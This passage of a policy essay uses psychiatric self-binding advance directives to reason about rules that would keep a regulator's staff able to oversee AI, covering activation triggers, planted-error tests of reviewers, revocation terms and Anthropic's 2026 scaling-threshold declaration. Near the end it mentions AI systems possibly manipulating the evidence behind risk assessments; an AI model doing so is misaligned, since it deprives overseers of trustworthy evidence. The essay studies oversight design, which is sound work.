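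Jessica's directive came closest to failing at this point. At least 13 health professionals dealt with her in the lead-up to her compulsory admission, but only two used the directive to plan her treatment, both psychiatrists in a team that included members of the pilot project. The records of only two clinical meetings mention the directive, and at one of those Jessica raised it herself.

Legal force does not solve this problem. One Dutch professional told van Melle et al. about a patient whose directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted. Her outpatient team did not tell the ward about the directive for a week. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill, but staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

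The crisis team finds Helen's directive. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, come to her flat. They can detain her only if all three agree that detention is necessary and lawful. Helen says that she has never felt better and that her sister wrote the directive to get control of the bakery. The three compare her speech and behaviour with her own description in the directive, conclude that she lacks capacity and detain her for treatment. The detention can last up to six months at first, though the treating clinician or a tribunal can release her at any point.

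The power to do this came from the Mental Health Act. Helen's directive only records when she would like that power to be used. Stephenson and colleagues explain in their case report that the directive is legally a request, which should inform the decision but cannot determine it.

### Discharge and review

Helen begins to recover her judgement after about a month and goes home two weeks later. She then meets her psychiatrist and her sister to discuss whether the directive worked and what to change.

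When researchers interviewed Jessica almost a year after her detention, she still wanted clinicians to follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and was pleased that at least some had taken her document seriously. But she had found the assessment frightening, partly because so many people came into her home. She revised the directive to ask that the police come only if necessary, and explained how their presence affected her children. Dutch patients also described improving their directives after each episode. A regulator that has never lost its ability to supervise AI could learn similar lessons from exercises in which its staff must work without the AI checker.

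Some patients write directives requesting things that clinicians will not provide. A Dutch patient wanted biperiden instead of an antipsychotic for his psychotic episodes. Biperiden mostly treats the side effects of antipsychotics, so his doctors probably refused because the request conflicted with professional standards. He said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. A psychiatrist or facilitator could have told him while he was drafting the directive that nobody would follow that instruction. A commitment that its enforcers consider unworkable can damage trust even if it never takes effect.

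### Four elements and a narrower version

Helen's document would not count as self-binding under every definition. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed the academic literature and found four elements in the published definitions. Each definition has at least one of them, and most have several:

- The directive is a type of advance decision-making document.
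- The person uses it to request treatment in a future mental health crisis.
- It instructs clinicians to override a refusal and arrange involuntary treatment.
- The person cannot revoke it in the situation for which they wrote it.

Helen has made an advance decision and requested treatment. She has also asked clinicians to override her refusal, but English law does not oblige them to do so, and it does not protect the document from cancellation.

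Definitions of self-binding directives often don't say whether the directive applies while the person still has capacity. A capacity-sensitive directive overrides only refusals made without capacity, while a capacity-insensitive one also overrides refusals by a person who fully understands the decision. Stephenson and colleagues recommend the capacity-sensitive version because it avoids some of the most serious objections. One objection compares self-binding to selling oneself into slavery, and John Stuart Mill thought a contract to do that could not be valid. The comparison is much weaker if the person keeps the right to refuse for as long as she can decide for herself.

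The narrower version depends entirely on a capacity assessment. Gergel and Owen report a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. But Helen wants doctors to intervene before she would normally be admitted, when it may be much less clear whether her capacity is impaired.

### What the law provides

Few countries have laws on self-binding directives. The Netherlands has had such a law since 2008, and a new act on compulsory care replaced the original rules in 2020. Gergel and Owen describe the 2008 version as capacity-insensitive because it did not require a finding that the patient had lost capacity. A psychiatrist interviewed by van Melle et al. said the advantage of a directive under the current act was that his patient could receive compulsory treatment before the situation became serious enough to meet the ordinary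 criteria.

In the Netherlands, Helen would wait much longer for an order. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the ordinary procedure. A public prosecutor starts preparing a petition and appoints a medical director, a psychiatrist responsible for the legal side of compulsory care. The medical director appoints an independent psychiatrist to examine the patient and a care manager to propose a treatment plan. The prosecutor then submits the petition to a civil judge, who decides. In an emergency, the mayor can authorise temporary compulsory care. Critics have called the act a "bureaucratic monster", and patients who want to activate a self-binding directive also face long and complex procedures. A draft bill on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, would amend the act but keep the self-binding declaration.

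Several American states have adopted parts of the self-binding directive. Stephenson and colleagues cite statutes in Washington, Minnesota and Oregon, and report that state laws include advance consent to mental health treatment and directives that a patient cannot revoke while she lacks capacity. In 2015 Gergel and Owen knew of only one state, Washington, with provision for a self-binding directive. A 2003 law there lets people consent to treatment in advance and waive the right to refuse it. The two accounts differ mainly over how many elements of a self-binding directive a law must contain to count as providing for one.

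In Australia, the effect of a self-binding directive can depend heavily on the details of state or territory law. *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment* (Del Villar and Ryan, 2020) compared these laws as they stood that year. The table applies its findings to Helen, assuming that she lacks capacity, resists treatment and does not meet the criteria for ordinary compulsory treatment.

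| State or territory | What Helen's doctors could do |
|---|---|
| Queensland | They must follow the directive if they consider it clinically appropriate, and may restrain her if it specifically authorises this |
| Victoria | They must follow it if they consider it clinically appropriate, but the law on restraint is unclear |
| South Australia | They may choose whether to follow it, and the law on restraint is unclear |
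| Northern Territory | They should ordinarily follow it, but the law on restraint is unclear |
| Western Australia | They should ordinarily follow it, but her change of mind cancels it, even if she lacks capacity |
| Australian Capital Territory | They need a tribunal's authorisation and may not use force |
| New South Wales and Tasmania | There is no statute, and under case law they must follow it if the treatment is ordinary, reasonable and appropriate |

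In Western Australia the directive would therefore fail Helen in the situation she wrote it for. In Canberra, which is in the Australian Capital Territory, it could remain in force despite her objection but still achieve nothing if she refused to open the door. Most of the statutes also let doctors depart from a directive if circumstances have changed, and some if it conflicts with good medical practice. Del Villar and Ryan argue that such broad exceptions make directives less useful, and want the law to make directives easier to enforce.

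England and Wales have legislation on advance choice documents, but it does not provide for self-binding. Section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, defines an advance choice document as a written statement, made while a person has capacity, of their decisions, wishes or feelings about future admission, detention or treatment for mental disorder in situations where they lack capacity. Health bodies must arrange for people to receive information about these documents and, where they consider it appropriate, help in writing one. They must also bear in mind the particular benefits of writing one in the year after leaving hospital.

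Helen could use an advance choice document to ask for early admission. Gergel, who advised the government on the reform, hoped in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* (2022) that people who want to bind themselves would be able to use the documents this way. But clinicians only have to take them into account. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, says clinicians will have to give a reason if they decide not to follow one. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), the act does not create a statutory right to make an advance choice document, although a parliamentary committee had recommended such a right.

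Even these limited duties did not take effect when the act became law. Section 44 is not among the provisions that Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists for commencement on 18 February 2026. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the law firm Hempsons thought most of the remaining changes were unlikely to take effect for about two years, because the government has to write a new code of practice and staff need retraining. In July 2026, Dalley, Woods and Crackett still expected the act to take effect in phases over ten years, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*.

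### What researchers and patients think of the idea

The 2023 review by Stephenson and colleagues covers 50 articles, selected from more than 3,400 search results. Only seven contain empirical evidence for their conclusions, and only one describes a full clinical case. The rest rely on ethical, legal or philosophical arguments.

| Reason | Number of the 50 articles |
|---|---|
| *In favour* | |
| Promotes the patient's autonomy | 38 |
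| Promotes wellbeing and reduces harm | 24 |
| Improves relationships | 15 |
| Helps to justify coercion | 14 |
| *Against* | |
| Diminishes the patient's autonomy | 26 |
| Too difficult to put into practice | 21 |
| Capacity is hard to assess | 18 |
| Unclear which self should have authority | 18 |
| Hard to legislate for | 17 |
| Causes harm | 3 |

These numbers count the articles that mentioned each reason, whether or not their authors agreed with it, and at least 14 articles must have mentioned autonomy as a reason both for and against directives. Part of the disagreement is about whether autonomy means living by one's long-term plans, which a directive supports, or doing what one wants at the time, which it restricts. The count also mixes capacity-sensitive directives with the broader kind, so some of the 26 articles may contain objections to something that Helen has not proposed.

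Patients seem much less divided. Of the 932 people surveyed, 719 (77%) supported self-binding directives, 13% were ambivalent and 10% were opposed. Gergel and colleagues found 82% support, but only among the 565 people who gave a usable explanation of their view. That figure is higher because ambivalent people were far less likely than the others to explain themselves. Van Melle et al. report that 69% in the same survey were in favour of including a self-binding clause in their own directive.

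The wording may also have encouraged agreement. The survey began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It then asked whether an advance care plan should still apply if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, without mentioning compulsory admission or force. But many respondents knew what was at stake, since about a third of the 565 had been formally detained, and this share was slightly higher among supporters than opponents. The survey is good evidence that many patients want this option, but it cannot show whether they would still want it after a team had enforced it against them.

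### Trials of ordinary directives

Randomised trials have mostly tested ordinary advance directives and crisis plans, which do not ask clinicians to override a refusal, and their results are mixed. In England, Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested joint crisis plans, which patients with psychosis agreed with their clinicians. During follow-up, doctors detained 18% of the patients with a plan and 20% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In France, Tinland and colleagues (2022) had peer workers, who have lived with mental illness, help patients write directives. Within a year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of those who received usual care.

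The peer workers may explain some of the difference, but the trials took place in different countries and health systems. Stephenson and colleagues report that clinicians' lack of engagement, which they found in Jessica's case, was also a problem in the English trial. The 2023 review cites wider evidence that third-party help is essential for patients to complete directives and for services to use them. It also cites two systematic reviews as evidence that advance planning can reduce involuntary admissions.

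None of this shows that self-binding directives work, because the trials treat compulsory admission as the outcome to avoid, whereas Helen wrote her directive to bring it about. If she had taken part in the French trial, her admission would have counted against the intervention, even if it had saved the bakery. A suitable trial would have to measure outcomes such as the time between the first warning signs and treatment, the debts patients ran up, how long they stayed in hospital and whether they later approved. For now there are only individual reports. One Dutch psychologist recalled a patient whose hospital stay could double if medication started late. Another interviewee thought that having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily, so nobody had to enforce the directive.

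The same measurement problem would arise with a rule that blocks the release of AI models. Counting every blocked release as a failure would make the rule look harmful, while counting every one as a success would reward needless delay. The regulator would have to find out whether the blocked models were dangerous, and it expects to lose the ability to make that kind of judgement.

### Why so few people use them

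People support advance directives far more often than they write them, and the Dutch experience suggests that a legal right to self-binding does not close this gap. More than a decade after the law first provided for self-binding directives, van Melle et al. described completion rates as very low and reported that clinicians rarely provided compulsory care under a directive. Despite considerable effort, they could recruit only seven patients who had one. Their interviewees blamed professionals' ignorance of the law, the work involved in drafting and some patients' lack of insight into their illness. The interviewees liked the directives and did not raise the deeper ethical objections found in the literature, but people who have chosen to write or support a directive are the least likely to object to it.

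The safeguards can also make directives less useful. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argues that too many detailed rules threaten to undermine the power the law was meant to give patients. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, yet authorisation took longer than the three days it should have. Mania can develop within a couple of days, so by the time a judge approves the directive, the patient may already meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory treatment, and the directive is no longer needed. Clinicians who have seen this have little reason to spend two hours helping another patient write a directive.

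van Melle et al. want to keep the judge but shorten the wait. Under their proposal, the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts would make a joint request, and the judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. The safeguard would then take less time than the crisis it is supposed to control. Someone drafting an oversight rule for AI would have to make the same comparison. If a company can release a model in a day and a court needs three months to enforce the rule against it, the rule will usually come into force after the release.

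## Deciding when capacity has fallen far enough

A fast procedure is of little use if nobody knows when to start it. Helen's directive took effect once three professionals agreed that she lacked capacity. The regulator's oversight rule also needs a trigger, one that works even when the reviewers believe their own ability hasn't declined.

### When a psychiatric directive takes effect

*Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Srebnik and Kim, 2006) compares several points at which a directive could take effect. American states with laws on these directives typically rely on a finding of incapacity, in which clinicians, sometimes with a court, decide that the patient cannot take in and weigh the information needed to choose a treatment. Srebnik and Kim consider this reasonable because the directive then covers the decisions that the patient can no longer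 make.

Under a stricter rule, the directive would take effect only after a court declared the patient incompetent on a continuing basis, for example by appointing a guardian. Everyone would then know whether the directive was in force. But few people have a guardian, even among those with severe and lasting mental illness, so doctors would hardly ever use it.

Involuntary commitment is another clear event. But American courts mostly commit people because they are dangerous, and a dangerous person may still be able to decide about treatment. Commitment also comes too late for some of the most useful instructions, such as how to calm a crisis before it leads to hospital, and it would have come too late for Helen.

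Patients can also define the point themselves, for example as when they make delusional remarks or spend a large amount of money in a short time. In Srebnik and Kim's own study, 62 of the 106 participants did this, most often choosing the moment when they used crisis services or entered hospital. These events are easier for a stranger to confirm than a change in someone's manner, though they usually come later.

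A sign chosen in advance to activate a directive can fail in two ways. A patient's next episode may differ from her last, so that she loses capacity without showing the behaviour she listed. She may also show the behaviour while she can still decide for herself, in which case the directive takes effect too early. When Srebnik and Kim wrote, only Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington allowed patients to define their own activation point, and none of the three laws included a rule for cases where the chosen sign conflicted with a clinical assessment.

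### Four abilities and the loss of insight

The most widely used account of decision-making capacity comes from Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, who divide it into four abilities:

- expressing a choice
- understanding the facts that bear on the decision
- appreciating what those facts mean for one's own situation
- reasoning about the options by weighing them against each other

A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. When Helen is manic, she states her choice clearly and can explain what mania is and what her medication does, but she doesn't accept that any of it applies to her. Psychiatrists call this impaired insight, and it mainly damages appreciation. The assessor learns almost nothing from hearing her say she is well, because she would say so whether or not it was true.

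The regulator's reviewers could decline just as unevenly. A reviewer can still approve or refuse a model, and she understands the summary she is given. But she may not appreciate that it has become her only source, or be able to reason about a test result it leaves out. If her manager asks whether she can still do the job, she will probably say yes in good faith.

Surveys do not solve this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a February 2026 risk report by the AI company Anthropic that drew on a survey about the use of its models. METR concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the way the questions were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

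Outward signs of trouble can also mislead an assessor. Srebnik and Kim tested 80 outpatients with severe mental illness and repeated hospital admissions. They averaged 30.7 on a general scale of functioning, which indicates major impairment in several areas of life, but their median scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning about a directive were close to the maximum. Similarly, an agency may still judge evidence well despite a long backlog and high staff turnover, or may have lost that ability even though its office is calm and clears every file on time.

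Clinicians commonly examine a patient's capacity more closely when her choice seems much more likely to harm than to help her. Srebnik and Kim accept this practice, but they warn against treating consent to the recommended treatment as proof of capacity, because assessors would then overlook patients who agree to everything and understand none of it. An agency would make the same mistake if it graded its reviewers by how often they agreed with the AI checker, because a reviewer who always agreed without reading the files would get the top score.

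### Triggers for an oversight rule

Each psychiatric activation point has a rough counterpart in the oversight of AI.

| Activation point for a directive | Counterpart for an oversight rule |
|---|---|
| Clinicians find that the patient lacks capacity | Reviewers fail a test of their ability to find faults |
| A court finds the patient incompetent | An outside body finds that the agency can no longer judge the evidence |
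| Involuntary commitment | A serious incident involving an approved model |
| A sign that the patient chose in advance | A model reaches a capability threshold |
| None | A calendar date |

A failed test is the most direct of these triggers because it measures the people whose ability is in question. An outside finding helps when the reviewers cannot see their own decline, but it may take months, and the outsiders need access to the agency's files and must not depend on the same AI tools as the reviewers.

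An incident is hard to deny once people know about it, but it doesn't show that the overseers have lost capacity. Competent reviewers sometimes approve a model that causes harm, and incompetent reviewers can, by luck, go years without an incident. An agency that has stopped finding faults may also fail to recognise an incident, or may accept an AI system's account of what caused it.

A capability threshold is attractive because it can take effect before any harm occurs. But it measures what the model can do rather than how well reviewers can supervise it. Reviewers with better tools might still be able to supervise a model that has crossed the threshold, and reviewers who have stopped practising might fail with a model far below it. Similarly, a patient's chosen warning sign may not match her actual capacity.

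If a rule takes effect on a fixed date, nobody can argue about whether it has been triggered. Psychiatrists have little use for dates as triggers because manic episodes are unpredictable, but dates may be more useful when supervision declines slowly, since there may be no single event to react to. A date chosen in 2026 for a rule to begin in 2030 will probably be too early or too late, so a date works better as a deadline by which the agency must test its staff.

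An agency could let any one of several triggers activate the rule, so that a decline missed by one might still set off another. This would also cause more false alarms, and a rule that takes effect too often without good reason gives its opponents an argument for repeal.

### Letting permission lapse

All of these triggers except the date share a weakness if the agency keeps its power to approve models until someone shows that it has lost the ability to supervise them. Someone has to run the test, commission the outside finding or recognise the incident, and impaired insight makes each of these less likely.

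The agency's authority to approve new models could lapse by default. A statute could grant it for six months at a time and renew it only if staff have passed a recent test without AI help. If the authority lapses, new releases have to wait until the staff pass, or go to another qualified body. Approvals would stop even if an official simply forgot to arrange the test, or if a minister cut its budget on the assumption that the reviewers were competent. Licensed reactor operators and airline pilots already work under a version of this rule, since they lose permission to serve when they lack enough recent practice.

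The law, by contrast, presumes that patients have capacity. Srebnik and Kim oppose routinely testing people who want to write a directive, because most of them have capacity, testing is a burden, and people who write directives about physical illness face no comparable requirement. These reasons are about protecting a person's freedom to run her own life. They carry much less weight for an official who has power over other people's safety, and whose job gives her no right to keep that power once she can no longer use it.

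A reversed default still has drawbacks. Like any halt to approvals, it works better for new models than for systems already in use. Companies waiting for approval will lobby for an easier test, and the agency's managers may agree because they also want to avoid a shutdown. A government might respond to a lapse by letting a minister approve models under emergency powers, and the minister would understand the evidence even less than the reviewers did.

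### A test with planted errors

The test can give the wrong result by chance. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, examiners plant 40 errors in safety files, and reviewers working without AI pass if they find at least 30. Every error in the example is equally hard to find, and catching one does not affect the chance of catching another. The last column shows a smaller test with 10 errors and a pass mark of 8.

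| Share of errors the reviewers truly catch | Chance of passing with 40 errors | Chance of passing with 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5% | 17% |
| 75% | 58% | 53% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 93% |

In a test with 40 errors, reviewers whose true detection rate is 60% pass about 3.5% of the time, while those whose true rate is 75% fail about 42% of the time. With 10 errors, those figures rise to about 17% and 47%, so both mistakes are more common on the shorter test.

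Reviewers who catch 75% of errors fail the longer test so often because their ability is exactly at the pass mark. If the agency lowered the mark from 30 to 27, these reviewers would fail only about 10% of the time, but the weaker reviewers would pass about 21% of the time. Failing capable reviewers delays some releases, while passing the weaker ones leaves the decision with people who miss two errors in five. The agency could avoid much of this tradeoff by training its staff well above the standard, since reviewers who catch 90% almost never fail the longer test.

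Retakes can make the standard easier to meet. If reviewers get three attempts, each with new errors to find, those who catch 60% have about a 10% chance of passing the longer test at least once, and about a 42% chance with the shorter one. The rule should therefore require retraining before a second attempt or count all attempts together. It should also set a limit on false alarms.

The kind of errors examiners plant matters as much as the number. Gan and Gan advise testing people on the cases they would face if the checker failed. A checker may fail because the work has moved beyond what it was validated for, in which case reviewers would face unfamiliar material. Removing the checker also does not guarantee that a reviewer's judgment is independent, because the reviewer and an AI model may both rely on the same faulty reference document.

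A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass because examiners can plant only the kinds of error they know. They can make a pass more informative by adding errors from recent incidents and asking outside specialists to invent new ones.

### The grey zone

Capability thresholds are much harder to apply than tests of the reviewers, because examiners can check a reviewer's answers against a key, but nobody has a key for whether a new model is dangerous.

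Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from a model is low, but cannot make a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic was in this zone in May 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards, including protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, because it could not argue convincingly enough that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

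In the grey zone, the outcome depends on where the trigger places the burden of proof. A rule that stops a release when the regulator shows that the model is dangerous would do nothing throughout those nine months, while a rule that stops it until the company shows that the model is safe would apply the whole time, and perhaps for years. A reversed default based on the reviewers' test scores has the advantage that examiners can mark a test in days. The test can establish that the people looking at the evidence are qualified, even if they then have to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

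What a company must do after crossing a threshold also affects whether it will admit to crossing it. Anthropic's earlier policy required very expensive safeguards or a pause in development at higher thresholds, a commitment the company dropped when it rewrote the policy in February. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified the change partly by saying that the old rules had given it a reason not to declare that it had reached the thresholds. Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. His account supports his defense of the new policy, and he doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable calls. But it is also an insider's admission about his own employer, and the incentive he describes is easy to believe.

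Reviewers whose jobs depend on passing a test have a similar incentive, so somebody else should set and mark it. Smaller consequences would help too. A first warning sign might only bring in an outside reviewer, while stronger evidence would halt approvals. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it may be sensible to supplement its threshold for automated research with earlier or more easily measured thresholds that have less demanding consequences.

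Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. Before February 2026 it had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. The February version replaced both with a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It explained that steady progress need not lead to further acceleration, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but because the company bound by the threshold is also the one rewriting it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change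 is an honest correction or just suits the company.

### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

Under the July version, either of two findings meets the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate. The company compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

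Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling the pace is a far larger change than doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double the pace.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but a factor above 2 also seemed plausible to it. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's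 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. On the main benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5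 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

A sharp threshold fits these numbers poorly, because the choice of analysis would determine whether a rule set at 2 takes effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public study that Anthropic had already passed that threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. A rule could instead take effect once an outside evaluator can no longer rule out a doubling. On METR's figures, this had happened by 5 November at the latest.

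Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the declaration appeared in an amended prospectus for the company's sale of shares. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, the company had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

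The words "or expect" made the earlier declaration possible. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Anthropic noticed late despite having a written threshold, access to all its own data and staff assigned to watch for the change, so an outside regulator should expect to do worse.

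Outsiders find forecasts harder to check than results, which is a drawback of using expected decline as a trigger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore knows that Anthropic considers the threshold met and that METR, a well-informed outsider, broadly agrees about the acceleration, but cannot work through the reasoning.

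The declaration is some evidence that a company will announce an unwelcome finding about itself. It is weaker evidence than under the old policy, because crossing the threshold no longer implies a pause. Crossing it now commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by AI systems. Legal risk may also have influenced the declaration, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

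In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its growing use of Claude could make parts of its work difficult for any group of people to understand and control. In its scaling policy's recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic also warns that by the time a developer reaches this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the developer's risk assessments and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. It therefore recommends that analysts consider whether key evidence is suspect. A regulator that waited for proof of lost capacity might have to rely on material the models had helped to produce. It would do better to set the trigger early enough for its staff to check the evidence themselves.

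## Who may revoke a commitment, and by what test

A trigger set early will bind people who still feel competent, and some of them will ask to be released. The regulator's successors may argue, perhaps rightly, that the rule requiring staff to repeat tests by hand is out of date because the AI summaries have been accurate for years. The agency needs some way to cancel the rule in case it does harm, but if anyone can cancel it, it will probably disappear the first time it gets in the way. A commitment therefore needs terms for its own revocation.

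### Revocation rules in directive law

When Srebnik and Kim compared American state laws in 2006, 21 states had statutes specifically about psychiatric advance directives. All but five of them prohibited patients from revoking a directive while they lacked capacity.

| Rule | When the patient can cancel | States |
|---|---|---|
| Free revocation | Whenever she can communicate the wish | Michigan and Kentucky |
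| Capacity required | Only while she has capacity | Most of the others |
| Choice at signing | Depends on what she chose when she signed | Arizona and Washington |
| No stated rule on capacity | Unclear | Maryland |

Free revocation is the easiest rule to apply, since clinicians need only know that the patient has changed her mind. But it would let Helen cancel her directive during a manic episode. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention*, see a similar problem in the United Nations convention on disability rights. They argue that the responsible committee's interpretation of the convention makes directives ineffective where patients could use them most, and that advance instructions should be able to override current preferences.

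A directive stays in force during the crisis if the patient must have capacity to revoke it. Most states with this rule use the same definition of incapacity for activating a directive and for revoking it, so a patient cannot revoke a directive while it is in effect. An agency could do the same by using the test with planted errors for both steps. If its staff failed, the oversight rule would take effect, and the staff could not repeal it until they passed.

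Washington State lets a patient choose in advance whether she can revoke her mental health directive while incapacitated. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) requires every directive to state that choice. While she has capacity, she can revoke all or part of the directive in writing, in any form. While she lacks capacity, she can revoke it only if she chose that option when she signed. Counsel Stack's *Revocation—Waiver* (2026) gives the same wording as current law, and the law review note *The Choice to Limit Choice* recommends that other states adopt similar provisions.

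The statute also distinguishes revocation from waiver. If a patient with capacity accepts a treatment she refused in her directive, she waives that provision, but the directive remains in force. A regulator could likewise grant a documented exception for one model without repealing the rule for the others. Under the statute, a directive that would expire while the patient is incapacitated stays in force until she regains capacity. An oversight rule with an end date needs a similar extension, because it might otherwise expire when the agency is least able to decide whether to renew it.

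Suppose Helen lived in Seattle, had signed an irrevocable directive consenting to hospital admission, and now refused to go. Before the hospital could admit her, a clinician there and a second professional would have to find that she lacked capacity. If she had named her sister as her agent, her sister would have to consent too. The clinician would also have to record that no less restrictive setting would do. The professionals would have to assess her capacity within 48 hours of a request and again within 120 hours of admission. If they missed either deadline, the law would treat her as having capacity. The directive could authorise no more than 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period. If she asked to leave and took steps to do so, staff would have to let her go unless they could detain her under ordinary commitment law.

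An irrevocable directive in Washington is therefore easier to escape than it sounds. The deadlines favour release because a patient's liberty is at stake. An oversight rule could do the opposite, requiring several people to agree before it is lifted and staying in force if a deadline is missed.

### Override by clinicians and the state

Other people can sometimes set a directive aside when the patient cannot. In Washington, clinicians must follow a directive as far as possible but may depart from it if following it would breach the law or the accepted standard of care, if the treatment is unavailable, or if following it in an emergency would endanger someone's life or health. In Scotland, according to *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, clinicians and the mental health tribunal can override an advance statement if they respect the principles of the Mental Health Act and record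 their reasons. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) finds that Swiss clinicians have a broader power and can override a psychiatric directive when the patient meets the criteria for involuntary commitment, even if she has capacity.

An American court limited such overrides in a case brought by Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman with paranoid schizophrenia. In 1997 one hearing found her competent to refuse medication, but a later one found her incompetent, and staff then medicated her over her objection. In April 1999, while out of hospital, she signed a document naming a substitute decision-maker and refusing all psychiatric medication. She sued the state less than two weeks later.

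She challenged Act 114, a 1998 Vermont law that let health care professionals ask a family court for permission to medicate a committed patient despite the patient's directive. The court first had to leave the directive in effect for 45 days. If the patient had not improved significantly by then and was still incompetent, the court could disregard the directive when deciding the case.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit struck down this override in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), holding that it violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because it applied only to people with mental illness. Someone equally incompetent through physical illness could lose the protection of her directive only if a probate court appointed a guardian. Vermont argued that committed patients were dangerous, but the court replied that some were a danger only to themselves, and that the state did not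 reassess the danger at the time of the override, at least 45 days after commitment. The court left Vermont free to write an override that covered every incompetent person, where following the directive would substantially burden the state's interests. By then Hargrave had revoked her own directive, and the case continued on behalf of other patients.

Appelbaum (2004), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and the Treatment of Committed Patients*, feared that hospitals might fill with patients they could neither treat nor discharge. But he acknowledged that most people use directives to choose between treatments, and few use them to refuse all medication. A letter in reply, *Hargrave v. Vermont and the Quality of Care*, described the Hargrave ruling as a modest extension of disability law.

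Hargrave wanted her directive to prevent treatment and Helen wants hers to start it, but both need protection from people who would prefer to ignore the document. The most likely threat to an oversight rule is a minister with emergency powers. The judges' objection to relying on old findings applies here too, so if a minister declares an emergency in March to approve one model, that declaration should not be enough to approve another in June.

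### Testing capacity when someone wants to revoke

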